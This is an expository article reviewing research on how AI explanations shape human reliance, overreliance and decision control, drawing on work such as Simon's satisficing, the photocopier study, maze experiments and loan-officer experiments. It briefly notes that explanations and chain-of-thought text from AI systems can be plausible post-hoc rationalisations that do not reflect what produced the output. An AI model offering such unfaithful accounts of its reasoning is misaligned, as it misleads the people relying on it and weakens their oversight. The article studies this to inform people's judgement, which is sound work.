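# How AI explanations affect human reliance and control over decisions

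## Explanations, reliance and limited attention

AI systems that advise people often give reasons along with the advice. Software that reads X-rays may highlight part of the image, a credit-scoring program may list the factors that lowered an applicant's score, and a chatbot may write a paragraph of argument. Each of these is an *explanation*, in the broad sense of anything a system shows as a reason for its output. Explainable AI, the field that builds and studies explanations, grew out of the worry that people cannot see inside modern AI systems and so cannot tell when to believe them. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues write in *Explanations considered harmful* that an explanation ideally lets the user work out whether to follow or disregard advice. Explanations sometimes do this, but they can also make wrong advice more convincing.

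An emergency doctor might see a patient with a fever and a cough. Software reads the chest X-ray, diagnoses pneumonia and highlights a pale patch low in the left lung. It also displays a written explanation that such a patch, in a patient with a fever, suggests a bacterial infection. The doctor can prescribe antibiotics or keep looking for another cause while other patients wait.

The doctor will probably take the highlight as a report of what led to the diagnosis, but it may not be one. Cabitza and colleagues point out that the module that generates the advice and the module that generates the explanation typically operate independently and often use different techniques. An explanation produced after the output, by a separate method or a further step of the model, is a *post-hoc explanation*. It can still be *faithful*, meaning that it correctly describes what caused the output. But sicker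 patients tend to get portable X-rays, and portable machines leave a marker in the corner of the image. If the diagnosis depended on that marker and the highlighting program picked out the pale patch anyway, the highlight would be a *post-hoc rationalisation*, which justifies an output with reasons that did not produce it. It would also be *plausible*, meaning that it would convince its reader, since pneumonia does look like that.

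Large language models (LLMs), which learn from text and can write recommendations and reasons in ordinary language, make the difference harder to spot. Many write a *chain of thought*, a step-by-step text that comes before or with the answer. Because of where it appears, this text looks like a record of the reasoning, but it may not be a faithful one.

*Reliance* means acting on an AI's recommendation, and researchers measure it by how often people follow the recommendation or switch to it. If the AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and the doctor prescribes antibiotics as a result, that is *overreliance*. One common cause is *automation bias*, the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own evidence or judgement. A decision that goes against the recommendation is an *override*. *Appropriate reliance* means following correct recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. To measure the effect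 of explanations, experimenters often compare explained recommendations with a *recommendation alone*, which some studies call black-box advice.

Raees and Papangelis (2026) distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, an observable behaviour, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments. They note that a person can have one without the other. For example, a doctor may distrust the software but still follow its advice because there is nobody else to ask.

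The doctor has *decision control* if they see the decision, can judge it, can change it, and would change it if it were wrong. A "reject" button lets the doctor change a diagnosis, but it helps very little if they find the wrong diagnosis as convincing as the right one.

### Bounded rationality

The most useful theory for understanding how closely a doctor will look at an AI's explanation is now called *bounded rationality*. It concerns how people choose with limited information and limited powers of computation. The American social scientist Herbert Simon set out to develop such a theory in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). He criticized the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows every option, knows what each will lead to, and can calculate which is best. Simon saw a "complete lack of evidence" that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity.

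In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and accepts the first that is at least $15,000. The seller uses a pay-off function with only two values, 1 for satisfactory and 0 for unsatisfactory, instead of one that ranks every outcome. This kind of simplification can greatly reduce the number of options to examine. Simon estimated that a sequence of sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game allows about 10^24 legal variations. By looking for a good move instead of the best one, he could reduce the variations worth examining to fewer than 100.

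Simon called this way of choosing *satisficing*. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), he explained that decision-makers have some aspiration for how good an option should be and stop searching when they find one that meets it. The aspiration rises when good options are plentiful and falls when they are scarce. The doctor with the highlighted X-ray is in much the same position as the seller. If "pneumonia, because of this patch" is good enough to act on, the doctor stops searching and never considers heart failure.

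The doctor cannot observe whether the explanation is faithful, so she has to judge whether it is good enough by some other measure. Simon had met a similar problem in Milwaukee in the 1930s, where two officials who ran the city's playgrounds together kept arguing over how to split money between maintenance and play supervision. The textbook economic method was to compare the marginal return on each, but nobody could measure it. Each official therefore relied on a more tangible idea of what a playground was for. The public works administrator saw it as a green space in a gray city, and the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play with adult guidance. Simon concluded that people who cannot connect their actions to their real goal judge those actions by a lesser goal that they can connect them to.

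A reader short of time can do the same with an explanation. Checking whether it is true takes work, but anyone can tell at a glance whether it reads smoothly, is long and detailed, and fits what they already suspected. Readers are therefore likely to use these qualities as stand-ins for truth. This extends Simon's argument, which was about budgets and firms, and the evidence is better for fit with prior beliefs than for fluency or length. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) cites earlier studies in which plausible advice led people to trust incorrect information, especially where they had little prior knowledge. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers from systems that retrieve documents before they write. One answer in each pair was objectively better, but participants did not always trust that one more.

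Reading an explanation also takes attention. Jonaityte and Warglien's *Attention and Organizations* quotes Simon's 1971 remark that a wealth of information creates "a poverty of attention". A longer explanation gives the doctor more to check in the same amount of time.

### Reasons with nothing in them

If people judge reasons partly by how they look, a reason with no content should sometimes work. *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes the famous test of this. The psychologists approached 120 people who were about to use a library photocopier and asked to go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason ("because I'm in a rush") or an empty one ("because I have to make copies"), which the psychologists called "placebic", after the placebo. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages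 to copy than the other person, and as large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large favour | 24% | 24% | 42% |

When the favour was small, people complied about as often with an empty reason as with a real one. Langer and colleagues argued that people were following a script, roughly "favour plus reason, so comply", without attending to the reason itself. When the favour was large, people given an empty reason complied only as often as people given no reason.

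Popular accounts tend to leave out the second row and overstate the first. The statistician Andrew Gelman checked the numbers in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). The small-favour groups had 15 or 16 people each, so the jump from 60% to 93% is a difference of five people, or 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14. The evidence that the size of the favour mattered is weaker still, at 33 points with a standard error of 19. Gelman also quotes a 1985 paper by Folkes, who ran similar experiments at copying machines and did not replicate the result. Folkes found that the content of the reason mattered, with people giving way less often to "because I don't want to wait" than to "because I feel really sick". Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not.

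The psychologists' second experiment also gave mixed results. They mailed a pointless five-question survey to 40 Manhattan physicians and 40 people from the telephone directory. Among the physicians, 55% returned it when the cover letter had what the psychologists took to be a familiar form, and 32% when it did not. Among the people from the directory, the familiar form lowered the return rate, to 20% from 37%. The psychologists suggested afterwards that these people were probably used to a different kind of letter, which may be true, but almost any result can be explained after the fact.

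So "any reason will do" is too strong, but people may still look harder at a reason when saying yes would inconvenience them. That would be a concern for AI advice, because the doctor saves time by saying yes and has to make an effort to override the advice, whereas people at the photocopier lost time by saying yes.

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) applied the photocopier idea to software. The study came before chatbots that could write fluent reasons on any subject, and the researchers wrote theirs by hand. Thirty people used a mock-up of a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no reasons, and ten saw empty ones, for instance that the recommendation would give the best result "since it was calculated by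 the algorithm". The other ten read that the app had worked out calories and nutritional values from the mother's details, and saw how certain the system was.

Four of the ten people given empty reasons chose the salad, as did four of the ten given real reasons and none of the ten given no reasons. Trust ratings were also similar for empty and real reasons, and mostly higher than for no reasons. With groups this small, the result is weak evidence at best. If empty reasons made no difference, a split at least as uneven as four to none would still occur about 9% of the time. All thirty participants also had a background in IT. Because salad was not really a wrong answer, the study measured reliance rather than overreliance.

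A larger experiment found a more limited effect. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, had 189 Americans practise choosing the best age at which to claim Social Security, the US state pension. After each attempt, an AI agent gave one group useful reasons ("This person has a long lifespan, so they should file later"), a second group empty ones ("Filing at 70 produces the most benefits") and a third group none. In a test without help, people who had read useful reasons missed the best age by an average of 2.5 years, against 3.1 for those with empty reasons and 2.9 for those with none. Yet people were as satisfied with the agent when it gave empty reasons as when it gave useful ones, which suggests that asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor way to find out if it helps them. The experiment tested learning, so it does not show whether anyone would have followed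 bad advice.

Several studies, however, found that explanations can lower people's trust in an AI or their reliance on it. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), adding an explanation never raised people's reported trust, and lowered it for the most accurate system. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess which Eurovision songs were winners, and found that fewer of those who saw bogus explanations followed the AI.

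People rate a system lower when its reasons look bad to them, but they have difficulty noticing bad reasons. Cabitza and colleagues gave 22 master's students 19 logic puzzles with answers from a simulated chatbot, and attached misleading reasons to some of the correct answers. In one puzzle, the chatbot correctly excluded the word "flowers" from a list but said the other words were colours, when they were all names of flowers. The students got fewer puzzles right when a correct answer came with a misleading reason than when it came with a sound one, but they were not significantly less confident. The study is small, and the puzzles with misleading reasons may have been harder.

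Staying confident despite a bad reason resembles what the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the *illusion of explanatory depth*, in which people believe they understand how things work, even everyday things like a zip, in more detail than they do. The illusion tends to last until somebody asks for the details. Shymanski and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Chromik and colleagues that found the same illusion with AI. People who read explanations of individual outputs, especially people without expertise in the subject, thought they understood the system, but rated their understanding lower after taking a test on it. Reading about the patch makes our doctor feel that they understand the diagnosis, and an ordinary shift is unlikely to include a test that would correct this.

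### Accuracy and control in 100 cases

Knowing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without is not enough to settle these questions. Suppose, for example, that people face 100 cases with two possible answers each, and the AI recommends the right answer in 80 of them.

| Invented figures | Recommendation alone | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (of 80) | 64 | 76 |
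| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 8 | 14 |
| AI errors caught (of 20) | 12 | 6 |
| Correct final decisions (of 100) | 76 | 82 |

Each case has only two possible answers, so anyone who rejects a wrong recommendation gets the right answer. The number of correct decisions is therefore the number of right recommendations people followed plus the number of errors they caught. Over the 100 cases, that is 64 + 12 = 76 without reasons and 76 + 6 = 82 with them. Reasons raise accuracy by six percentage points, but they also reduce the number of AI errors people catch from 12, which is most of them, to 6, which is less than half.

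Both changes happen because people say yes more often when they are given reasons. They followed 72 recommendations without reasons and 90 with them. Signal detection theory, a standard model of yes-or-no judgements, separates a person's readiness to say yes from their ability to tell good recommendations from bad ones. On these figures, that ability hardly changes (1.09 without reasons and 1.12 with them, in the model's units), so the reasons barely helped people recognise bad recommendations. Saying yes more often still raises their score, because the AI is usually right. Somebody who accepted all 100 recommendations unread would score 80, which is higher than the careful people in the first column, but would have no decision control.

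The gain also depends on the AI staying as accurate as it is. If it starts to meet unfamiliar cases and is right in only 60 of 100, while people follow right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as before, they decide correctly in 72 cases without reasons and 69 with them. At those rates, reasons improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time. With the original, more accurate AI, reasons saved people from rejecting 12 good recommendations but led them to accept 6 more bad ones. Even then, reasons did more harm than good if accepting a bad recommendation is more than twice as harmful as rejecting a good one. That ratio is plausible for a doctor who might send a patient with heart failure home with antibiotics.

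Researchers studying control have to count the caught errors separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions and 13 reported overreliance. Some of the people who "followed" a right recommendation would have given that answer anyway, which even the full table above doesn't show. To deal with this, 20 of the 22 experiments had people answer first, then see the AI's advice, then decide whether to change their answer. Experimenters can then count how often people switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one, and how often they keep a right answer despite bad advice. This design is somewhat less realistic, because participants have already worked through the case when they see the AI's recommendation, and a busy doctor may not have.

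## Maze experiments on when people check an explanation

In the invented figures for 100 cases, reasons led people to accept more right recommendations and more wrong ones. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found this pattern in real experiments. In earlier research, people who saw an AI's explanations made better decisions than people working alone, but the AI was usually far better at the task than the people were. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with help from an AI that was right 87% of the time, so agreeing with the AI more often would have raised their score.

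Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks at which the AI was about as good as people. Online workers judged whether each of 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews was positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Workers earned an extra bonus if they got more than 90% of the reviews right, which they could not do by copying the AI. One group saw each of the AI's recommendations with its confidence as a percentage. Other groups also saw reasons, given as highlighted phrases in the reviews and short written arguments for the logic questions.

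On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time on their own, 89% when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence percentage, and 88% when they also saw highlights supporting the recommended answer. In all three tasks, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the recommendation and confidence alone. On the beer reviews and logic questions, reasons for the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, so overall accuracy changed little. Highlights that a researcher picked by hand worked no better overall than highlights picked by the software.

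The exception was the book reviews, where reasons raised accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes themselves and, because they got feedback after every review, learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of people in the book task said they mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the logic task. The result is a first hint that people resist a convincing reason when they can easily tell the answer is wrong.

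Explanations also made little difference on average across a much larger set of experiments. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They measured differences in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by how much individual scores vary. People working with an AI did worse than the better of the two would have done alone, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without, but the difference between those two figures was not statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues concluded that researchers might want to spend less time on explanations. However, the average effect could also be near zero if explanations helped in some conditions and did harm in others, as they did within the beer task.

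Newer research looks more favourable to explanations. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People's performance improved more, compared with working alone, when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). The researchers call this comparison exploratory and warn that it does not establish cause, since experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Because the baseline is people working alone, the improvement would also look the same if explanations simply made people agree more often with an AI that was better than they were.

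### Five experiments with mazes

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) proposed that explanations often failed to reduce overreliance because, in most experiments, checking them took about as much work as doing the task. If checking an answer about one paragraph means reading another paragraph of argument, a person might as well answer the question without help or accept the AI's answer. The researchers predicted that people would catch more errors if checking became much easier than doing the task.

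The researchers tested this with mazes because they could make a maze harder without changing anything else. Each maze had four possible exits, and participants had to say which one was real. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants also saw the AI's path to the exit. When the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it far enough could find the mistake. They measured overreliance as the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted. Across five studies, 731 people took part online.

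In the first study, 340 people worked on easy (10 by 10 squares), medium (25 by 25) or hard (50 by 50) mazes. Half saw only the suggested exit, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. Among people who saw only the suggestion, overreliance was much higher in medium mazes than in easy ones. Showing the path reduced overreliance in hard mazes but made no clear difference in easy ones, which people could solve at a glance. The researchers had predicted a reduction in medium mazes too, but did not find one. They had also expected the effect to depend on how much people enjoy thinking hard (their *need for cognition*), but in hard mazes it did not.

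The second study changed the difficulty of the explanation. Another 170 people got the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right, up..."), which they had to match to the maze step by step. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the drawn path, and about as many as people who saw no path. If merely giving a reason persuaded people, as the photocopier experiment suggested, the written directions should have led to more overreliance than showing no path would.

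| Study and maze | Comparison | Difference in overreliance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, no path | Medium maze against easy maze | 3.97 (2.53 to 5.48) |
| 1, easy | No path against drawn path | 0.16 (−1.68 to 2.17) |
| 1, medium | No path against drawn path | 0.92 (−0.31 to 2.08) |
| 1, hard | No path against drawn path | 1.74 (0.89 to 2.76) |
| 2, medium | Written directions against drawn path | 1.63 (0.56 to 2.78) |
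| 2, hard | Written directions against drawn path | 1.63 (0.69 to 2.57) |
| 3, hard | No path against path that stops at the wall | 3.34 (1.31 to 5.36) |
| 4, hard | 1-cent bonus against 50-cent bonus | 0.93 (0.41 to 1.46) |
| 4, hard | No path against drawn path, with bonuses | 2.47 (1.72 to 3.36) |

A positive number means that people accepted more wrong suggestions in the condition named first. The numbers are estimates from a statistical model and, judging by their size, are differences in log-odds. Roughly, someone who would accept half of the wrong suggestions in a hard maze without a drawn path would accept about 15% of them with one, with an interval from about 6% to 29%.

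In the third study, the researchers tried to make mistakes impossible to miss. In one new version, the drawn path stopped where it hit a wall, and in another it turned blue from that point on. Overreliance was 0% among the people who saw the blue path, but there were only 15 of them, and the researchers had not registered any predictions in advance. The blue path is also unrealistic, because software that could tell where its path crossed a wall could have avoided suggesting that path. Still, the result suggests that people reject a wrong answer once they know it is wrong. If so, the drawn path failed some people in the first study because they did not trace it carefully enough to find the wall.

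In the fourth study, 114 people each did some hard mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and other hard mazes for 50 cents. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was 50 cents. By the same rough translation, someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions at 1 cent would accept about 28% at 50 cents. The drawn path again reduced overreliance.

The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Its 76 participants chose repeatedly between a maze that earned 100 credits and came with only the suggestion, and a maze that earned fewer credits but also came with an explanation. After each choice, the software adjusted the credits offered for the second maze until the two options were about equally attractive. People gave up about 17 more credits for the drawn path in medium mazes than in easy ones, and about 19 more for a drawn path than for written directions.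 The sums were very small, since 100 credits were worth only ten cents in the medium mazes. Still, the results match the earlier studies in that people valued explanations more when they saved more work.

The five studies are good evidence that people check more when checking is easy and worthwhile, but it is less clear how far this extends beyond mazes. Vasconcelos and colleagues first tried a similar experiment in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages and the AI highlighted its answer in the text. They stopped early, with far fewer participants than planned, because the effect did not look large. They think the task was too easy, since people could skim even the longer passages. That is plausible, but the effect did not show up in a task that is closer to most people's work than solving mazes.

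### Why people check less as an AI improves

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain their results in terms of costs and benefits. A simple formula, which is an illustration rather than something they tested, shows how this could work. A person checks a recommendation if

**p × d × V > C**

where p is the chance that the AI is wrong, d is the chance that a check would find the error, V is the value of a right answer, and C is the cost of checking, including time and effort. The left-hand side is what a check can be expected to gain.

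Suppose that a right answer is worth 50 cents, a check finds 90% of errors, and the effort of checking feels like a loss of 5 cents. For simplicity, suppose also that anyone who finds an error can then give the right answer without further effort.

| Invented figures, 100 decisions | AI wrong 20% of the time | AI wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain from one check | 9 cents | 2.25 cents |
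| Cost of one check | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Does the person check? | Yes | No |
| AI errors caught | 18 | 0 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 2 | 5 |
| Earnings minus cost of checking | $44.00 | $47.50 |

With these figures, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI is wrong less than about 11% of the time. The person then accepts every answer, and more wrong answers get through with the better AI than with the worse one. They are still better off, because they save $5 worth of effort and lose only $1.50 in wrong answers, but they no longer have decision control.

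An explanation can keep people checking if it makes checking easy enough. If a drawn path cut the effort of a check from the equivalent of 5 cents to 2, checking would be worthwhile even with an AI that was wrong only 5% of the time. If written directions took more than 9 cents' worth of effort to follow, checking would not be worthwhile even with the worse AI. A smaller bonus lowers V, which reduces the gain from checking. At 1 cent per right answer, a check with the worse AI would gain less than a fifth of a cent.

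People decide whether to check an explanation based on how often they *think* the AI is wrong and what a right answer is worth *to them*. Checking takes effort only from our emergency doctor, but if the doctor sends home a patient with heart failure, the patient suffers most of the harm. Medicine has professional duties and malpractice law partly to close that gap.

The formula treats a check as all or nothing, but people can glance, skim, or look at one thing and ignore another. *Human and Machine* (2024), by Tamer Boyacı, Caner Canyakmaz and Francis de Véricourt, allows for this with a model from economics called *rational inattention*. People choose how closely to look and what to look for, and the effort of looking is proportional to how much they expect it to reduce their uncertainty. A machine first gives them accurate but possibly incomplete information, which takes no effort to absorb.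 They revise their beliefs, decide how much further to look, and then make the decision.

Boyacı and colleagues proved that in this model the machine's information always makes people more accurate overall, though it can make one type of mistake, such as a false alarm, more common. It can also make people work harder, and this happens when they have the least attention to spare, such as when they are rushed or multitasking.

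An example with invented figures helps explain why. Suppose that correctly diagnosing heart failure and correctly ruling it out are equally valuable to a doctor, and that attention takes an exhausted doctor twice as much effort as a rested one. It could then be worthwhile for the rested doctor to look closely if the chance of heart failure is between 12% and 88%, and for the exhausted doctor only if it is between 27% and 73%. For a patient with a 15% chance, the rested doctor investigates and the exhausted one rules out heart failure without looking. If software then reports a finding that raises the chance to 40%, the exhausted doctor investigates too. If it reports one that lowers the chance to 5%, neither doctor looks further.

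So fatigue makes people look less closely at any given level of doubt, but an AI can change how much doubt they have. Software that reports pneumonia with near certainty gives both kinds of doctor no reason to look. This does no harm on average in the model, where the machine's information is accurate. But an AI that is sometimes confidently wrong could make a doctor stop looking in the cases that need a second look, so the reassuring result about accuracy does not apply to overreliance.

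### Reasons that make an answer easier to check

If people check an AI's answer only when checking is easy, most explanations have a problem, because they do not make checking easier. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who had both worked on the beer and book experiment, made this argument in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They claim that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Showing how the AI reached the answer does not usually let a person do this.

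Fok and Weld's model case is a maze where the question is whether any route leads out. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can follow a drawn route and see that it works. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science. Nobody knows a fast general method for solving these problems, but a computer can check a proposed solution quickly. Questions of fact can be similar. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia that says so, the reader can accept the answer without reading the rest of the article.

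Highlighting is much less helpful for checking an AI's label on a film review. An AI might label a review positive and highlight a line praising the special effects. The line is positive, but the review may go on to call the film terrible, so the reader has to read all of it to check the label. Similarly, highlighting the pale patch on our doctor's X-ray shows where to look, but if several illnesses could cause such a patch, the doctor can't tell from the patch alone which one the patient has.

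Small changes to the question can also make an explanation useless. A path that runs into a wall shows that this route fails, but another route might still lead out. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, a path to one of them does not help much, because the reader still has to measure the distance to the other two. Fok and Weld predict that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help.

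Fok and Weld therefore think that, for a single decision, it hardly matters whether an explanation is faithful to how the AI reached its answer, although researchers have put a great deal of effort into making explanations faithful. A post-hoc rationalisation would still be useful if it let the reader confirm that the answer was right, just as someone checking a sum does not need to know how the other person worked it out. Faithfulness matters more for other purposes, such as finding out whether an AI will fail on new kinds of cases. It also matters when the reader cannot check the answer and has little to go on except the AI's account of how it reached it.

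To support their claim, Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier experiments by whether the explanations allowed verification and whether people working with the AI did better than either would alone. In all five results where the explanations allowed verification, people working with the AI did better. Only three of the other 24 showed this improvement, and in all three, people did just as well with recommendations and confidence scores but no explanations.

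The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting after the results were out, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of judgement. One of the five successes, from a study of quiz questions, is also doubtful because Bansal and colleagues had earlier listed that study as a case where the AI would have done better without the humans. In a stronger test, researchers would rate how easy the explanations are to check before running the experiment. The second maze study comes closest to this, since the researchers predicted that the drawn path would beat the written directions.

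### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

Cases where people skip an easy check are a harder test of the cost-benefit account. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is known for problems with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known problem from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people answer 10. Checking that answer takes a few seconds, because a 10-cent ball would mean a $1.10 bat and a total of $1.20.

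Some participants worked alone, and others could consult an AI chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly. In the first of three experiments, people with access to the chatbot scored 25 percentage points higher than people without it when the chatbot was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Across the research, participants accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to Kyle Orland's *Ars Technica* article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Accuracy fell by much less than 73 points partly because many people would have answered wrongly without the chatbot.

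Shaw and Nave call this *cognitive surrender*, meaning that people adopt an AI's answer as their own with little scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but stays in charge of the problem. As evidence, they note that using the chatbot made people more confident, even when their answer was wrong.

These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of explanations themselves, because Shaw and Nave varied whether the chatbot's answers were right but did not compare answers with reasons to answers without them. The results therefore cannot show how much of the acceptance was due to any reasons the chatbot gave, its fluent manner or simply the fact that it had an answer.

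Shaw and Nave's third experiment tests the formula's predictions about rewards and experience. People earned money for each right answer and found out after each question whether they had been right. The money should raise V, and the feedback should raise p for anyone who notices the chatbot making mistakes. Shaw and Nave report that money and feedback improved performance overall and may have made people somewhat less likely to surrender, but a faulty chatbot still lowered accuracy. Similarly, a larger bonus in the fourth maze study reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it.

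People with more trust in AI and a lower need for cognition surrendered more often. Both patterns fit the formula, because trust lowers p and a dislike of hard thinking raises C. But the formula can fit almost any result unless researchers ask people how often they think the AI is wrong and how tiresome they find checking. Without those answers, researchers can explain whatever people did by assuming they expected enough errors to make checking worthwhile, or too few.

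The people who surrendered can also be defended. Fok and Weld had argued three years earlier that researchers judge reliance by the wrong standard. Appropriate reliance is usually defined by whether each recommendation turned out to be right, which people could not have known in advance. Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and prefer *strategy-graded* reliance, which depends on whether people followed whichever was more likely to be right, themselves or the AI. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, an unsure person should follow the AI, and is not to blame in the rare case where it is wrong.

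Shaw and Nave's figures partly support this reply. If access to a chatbot adds 25 points when it is right and takes away 15 when it is wrong, people gain on average as long as it is right more than 37.5% of the time. The chatbots that most people had used before the experiment were surely right more often than that on short puzzles. Confidence in a wrong answer also isn't a clear sign of poor thinking. Someone with good grounds to believe that a chatbot is right 95% of the time should feel about 95% sure of each answer they take from it, including the wrong ones.

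Even experts sometimes want to defer to an AI tool. Vasconcelos and colleagues mention a study in which doctors said they had no time to read explanations of individual predictions and wanted evidence that the tool had passed clinical tests. Checking the tool once instead of checking every answer is sensible, because a good trial can show a hospital how often the tool is wrong, which no single explanation can.

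Deferring in this way may be rational, but it leaves the person unable to catch the AI's remaining errors. Deferring also depends on knowing how accurate the AI is now. Someone who stops checking stops collecting evidence about this, so their estimate of p stays the same. Participants in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned after every question whether they had been right, but a doctor who sends a patient home with antibiotics may never find out.

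## Loan decisions in which people declined the explanation

In the maze experiments, people skipped explanations that took too much effort to use. People may also skip an explanation because of what they might learn from it. Suppose a loan officer earns a bonus when borrowers repay. The officer wants to see an AI's risk score because it helps earn the bonus. But if the reasons behind the score show that the AI marked an applicant down for her race or gender, the officer may feel obliged to ignore the score and put the bonus at risk. The officer can avoid that choice by not asking for the reasons. Researchers call this *wilful ignorance*, which means not finding out how one's actions affect other people in order to have an excuse for acting selfishly.

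The economist Alex Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people treat AI explanations this way. He recruited 2,512 people online, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They acted as loan officers for a private American lender and read about two real loans, each for $10,000 to cover an unemployed borrower's living expenses. An AI put one borrower's risk of default below 10% and the other's above 90%. Participants could follow the AI and approve only the safer loan, or override it and approve both.

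Half the participants got a fixed bonus of 50 cents so that they would have no financial interest in the outcome, while the others got $1 if the loan was repaid, according to Altiorem's summary of the study, *Preference for explainable AI*. Chan described the other treatments in advance in a public plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (2025). About a quarter of participants would first choose whether to see the risk score, and the rest would see it automatically. Some people would then always get an explanation, some never would, and others would choose. Before choosing, people would read a hint that the AI might use financial factors, a hint that it might use demographic ones, or no hint. In one version, Chan replaced the borrowers' race and gender with whether their phone number was odd or even, which should be irrelevant to everyone.

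The explanations also varied. The vaguest only described how a neural network predicts risk. A second kind added the financial factors behind the high-risk borrower's score, and a third added race and gender to those. Chan used SHAP, a common post-hoc explanation method, to calculate each factor's contribution. SHAP averages how much a factor changes the score when added to every possible combination of the others.

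### Who skipped the explanation

About 80% of participants chose to see the risk score, but only about 45% chose to see the explanation, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*. People whose bonus depended on repayment were more likely than those on fixed pay to ask for the score. They were also 8.8 percentage points, or 19.5%, more likely to skip the explanation, according to Altiorem. Those two numbers imply that about 45% of people on fixed pay skipped it, compared with somewhat more than half of those paid for repayment.

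Lack of time or interest could be why so many people on fixed pay skipped the explanation. But it doesn't account well for the difference between the groups, because Chan assigned the pay schemes at random and the explanation took equally long to read under both. A better alternative is that people paid for repayment had no use for the explanation. One borrower's risk was below 10% and the other's was above 90%, so they already knew which choice was likely to earn the bonus.

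The phone numbers help to rule out the possibility that people skipped the explanation just because it could not help them earn the bonus. If that were the reason, they should have skipped it as readily when it could not mention race or gender, but the difference between the two pay schemes almost vanished. The difference also shrank when the hint mentioned only financial factors, and it was about 10 points in a condition that drew attention to checking for bias. So the bonus put people off learning about discrimination in particular.

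This still leaves some doubt about whether the ignorance was wilful. Someone who has firmly decided to take the bonus has no use for information about race, while someone on fixed pay might want it to be fair. The first person would therefore skip the explanation more often, even with no wish to protect their conscience. Replacing race and gender with phone numbers would remove that difference too.

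Chan's other results suggest that conscience did matter for some people. When the explanation showed that race and gender had raised a borrower's risk score, participants were 7.4 percentage points more likely to treat the borrowers equally, a relative rise of 40.6%, which implies an increase from about 18% to about 26%. The rise remained after Chan accounted for how accurate people thought the AI was, so distrust of its predictions does not seem to explain why they overrode it. Learning the reason made these people feel obliged to do something that might cost them money. Most people still did not override the AI after learning about the bias.

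Participants could also punish others by reducing their bonuses. On average, they took 13.3% of the earnings of people who had accepted a biased recommendation while being paid for loan repayment. The penalties were 51% higher for people who had chosen not to learn whether race and gender played a part. People may therefore think declining an explanation excuses them more than others think it does.

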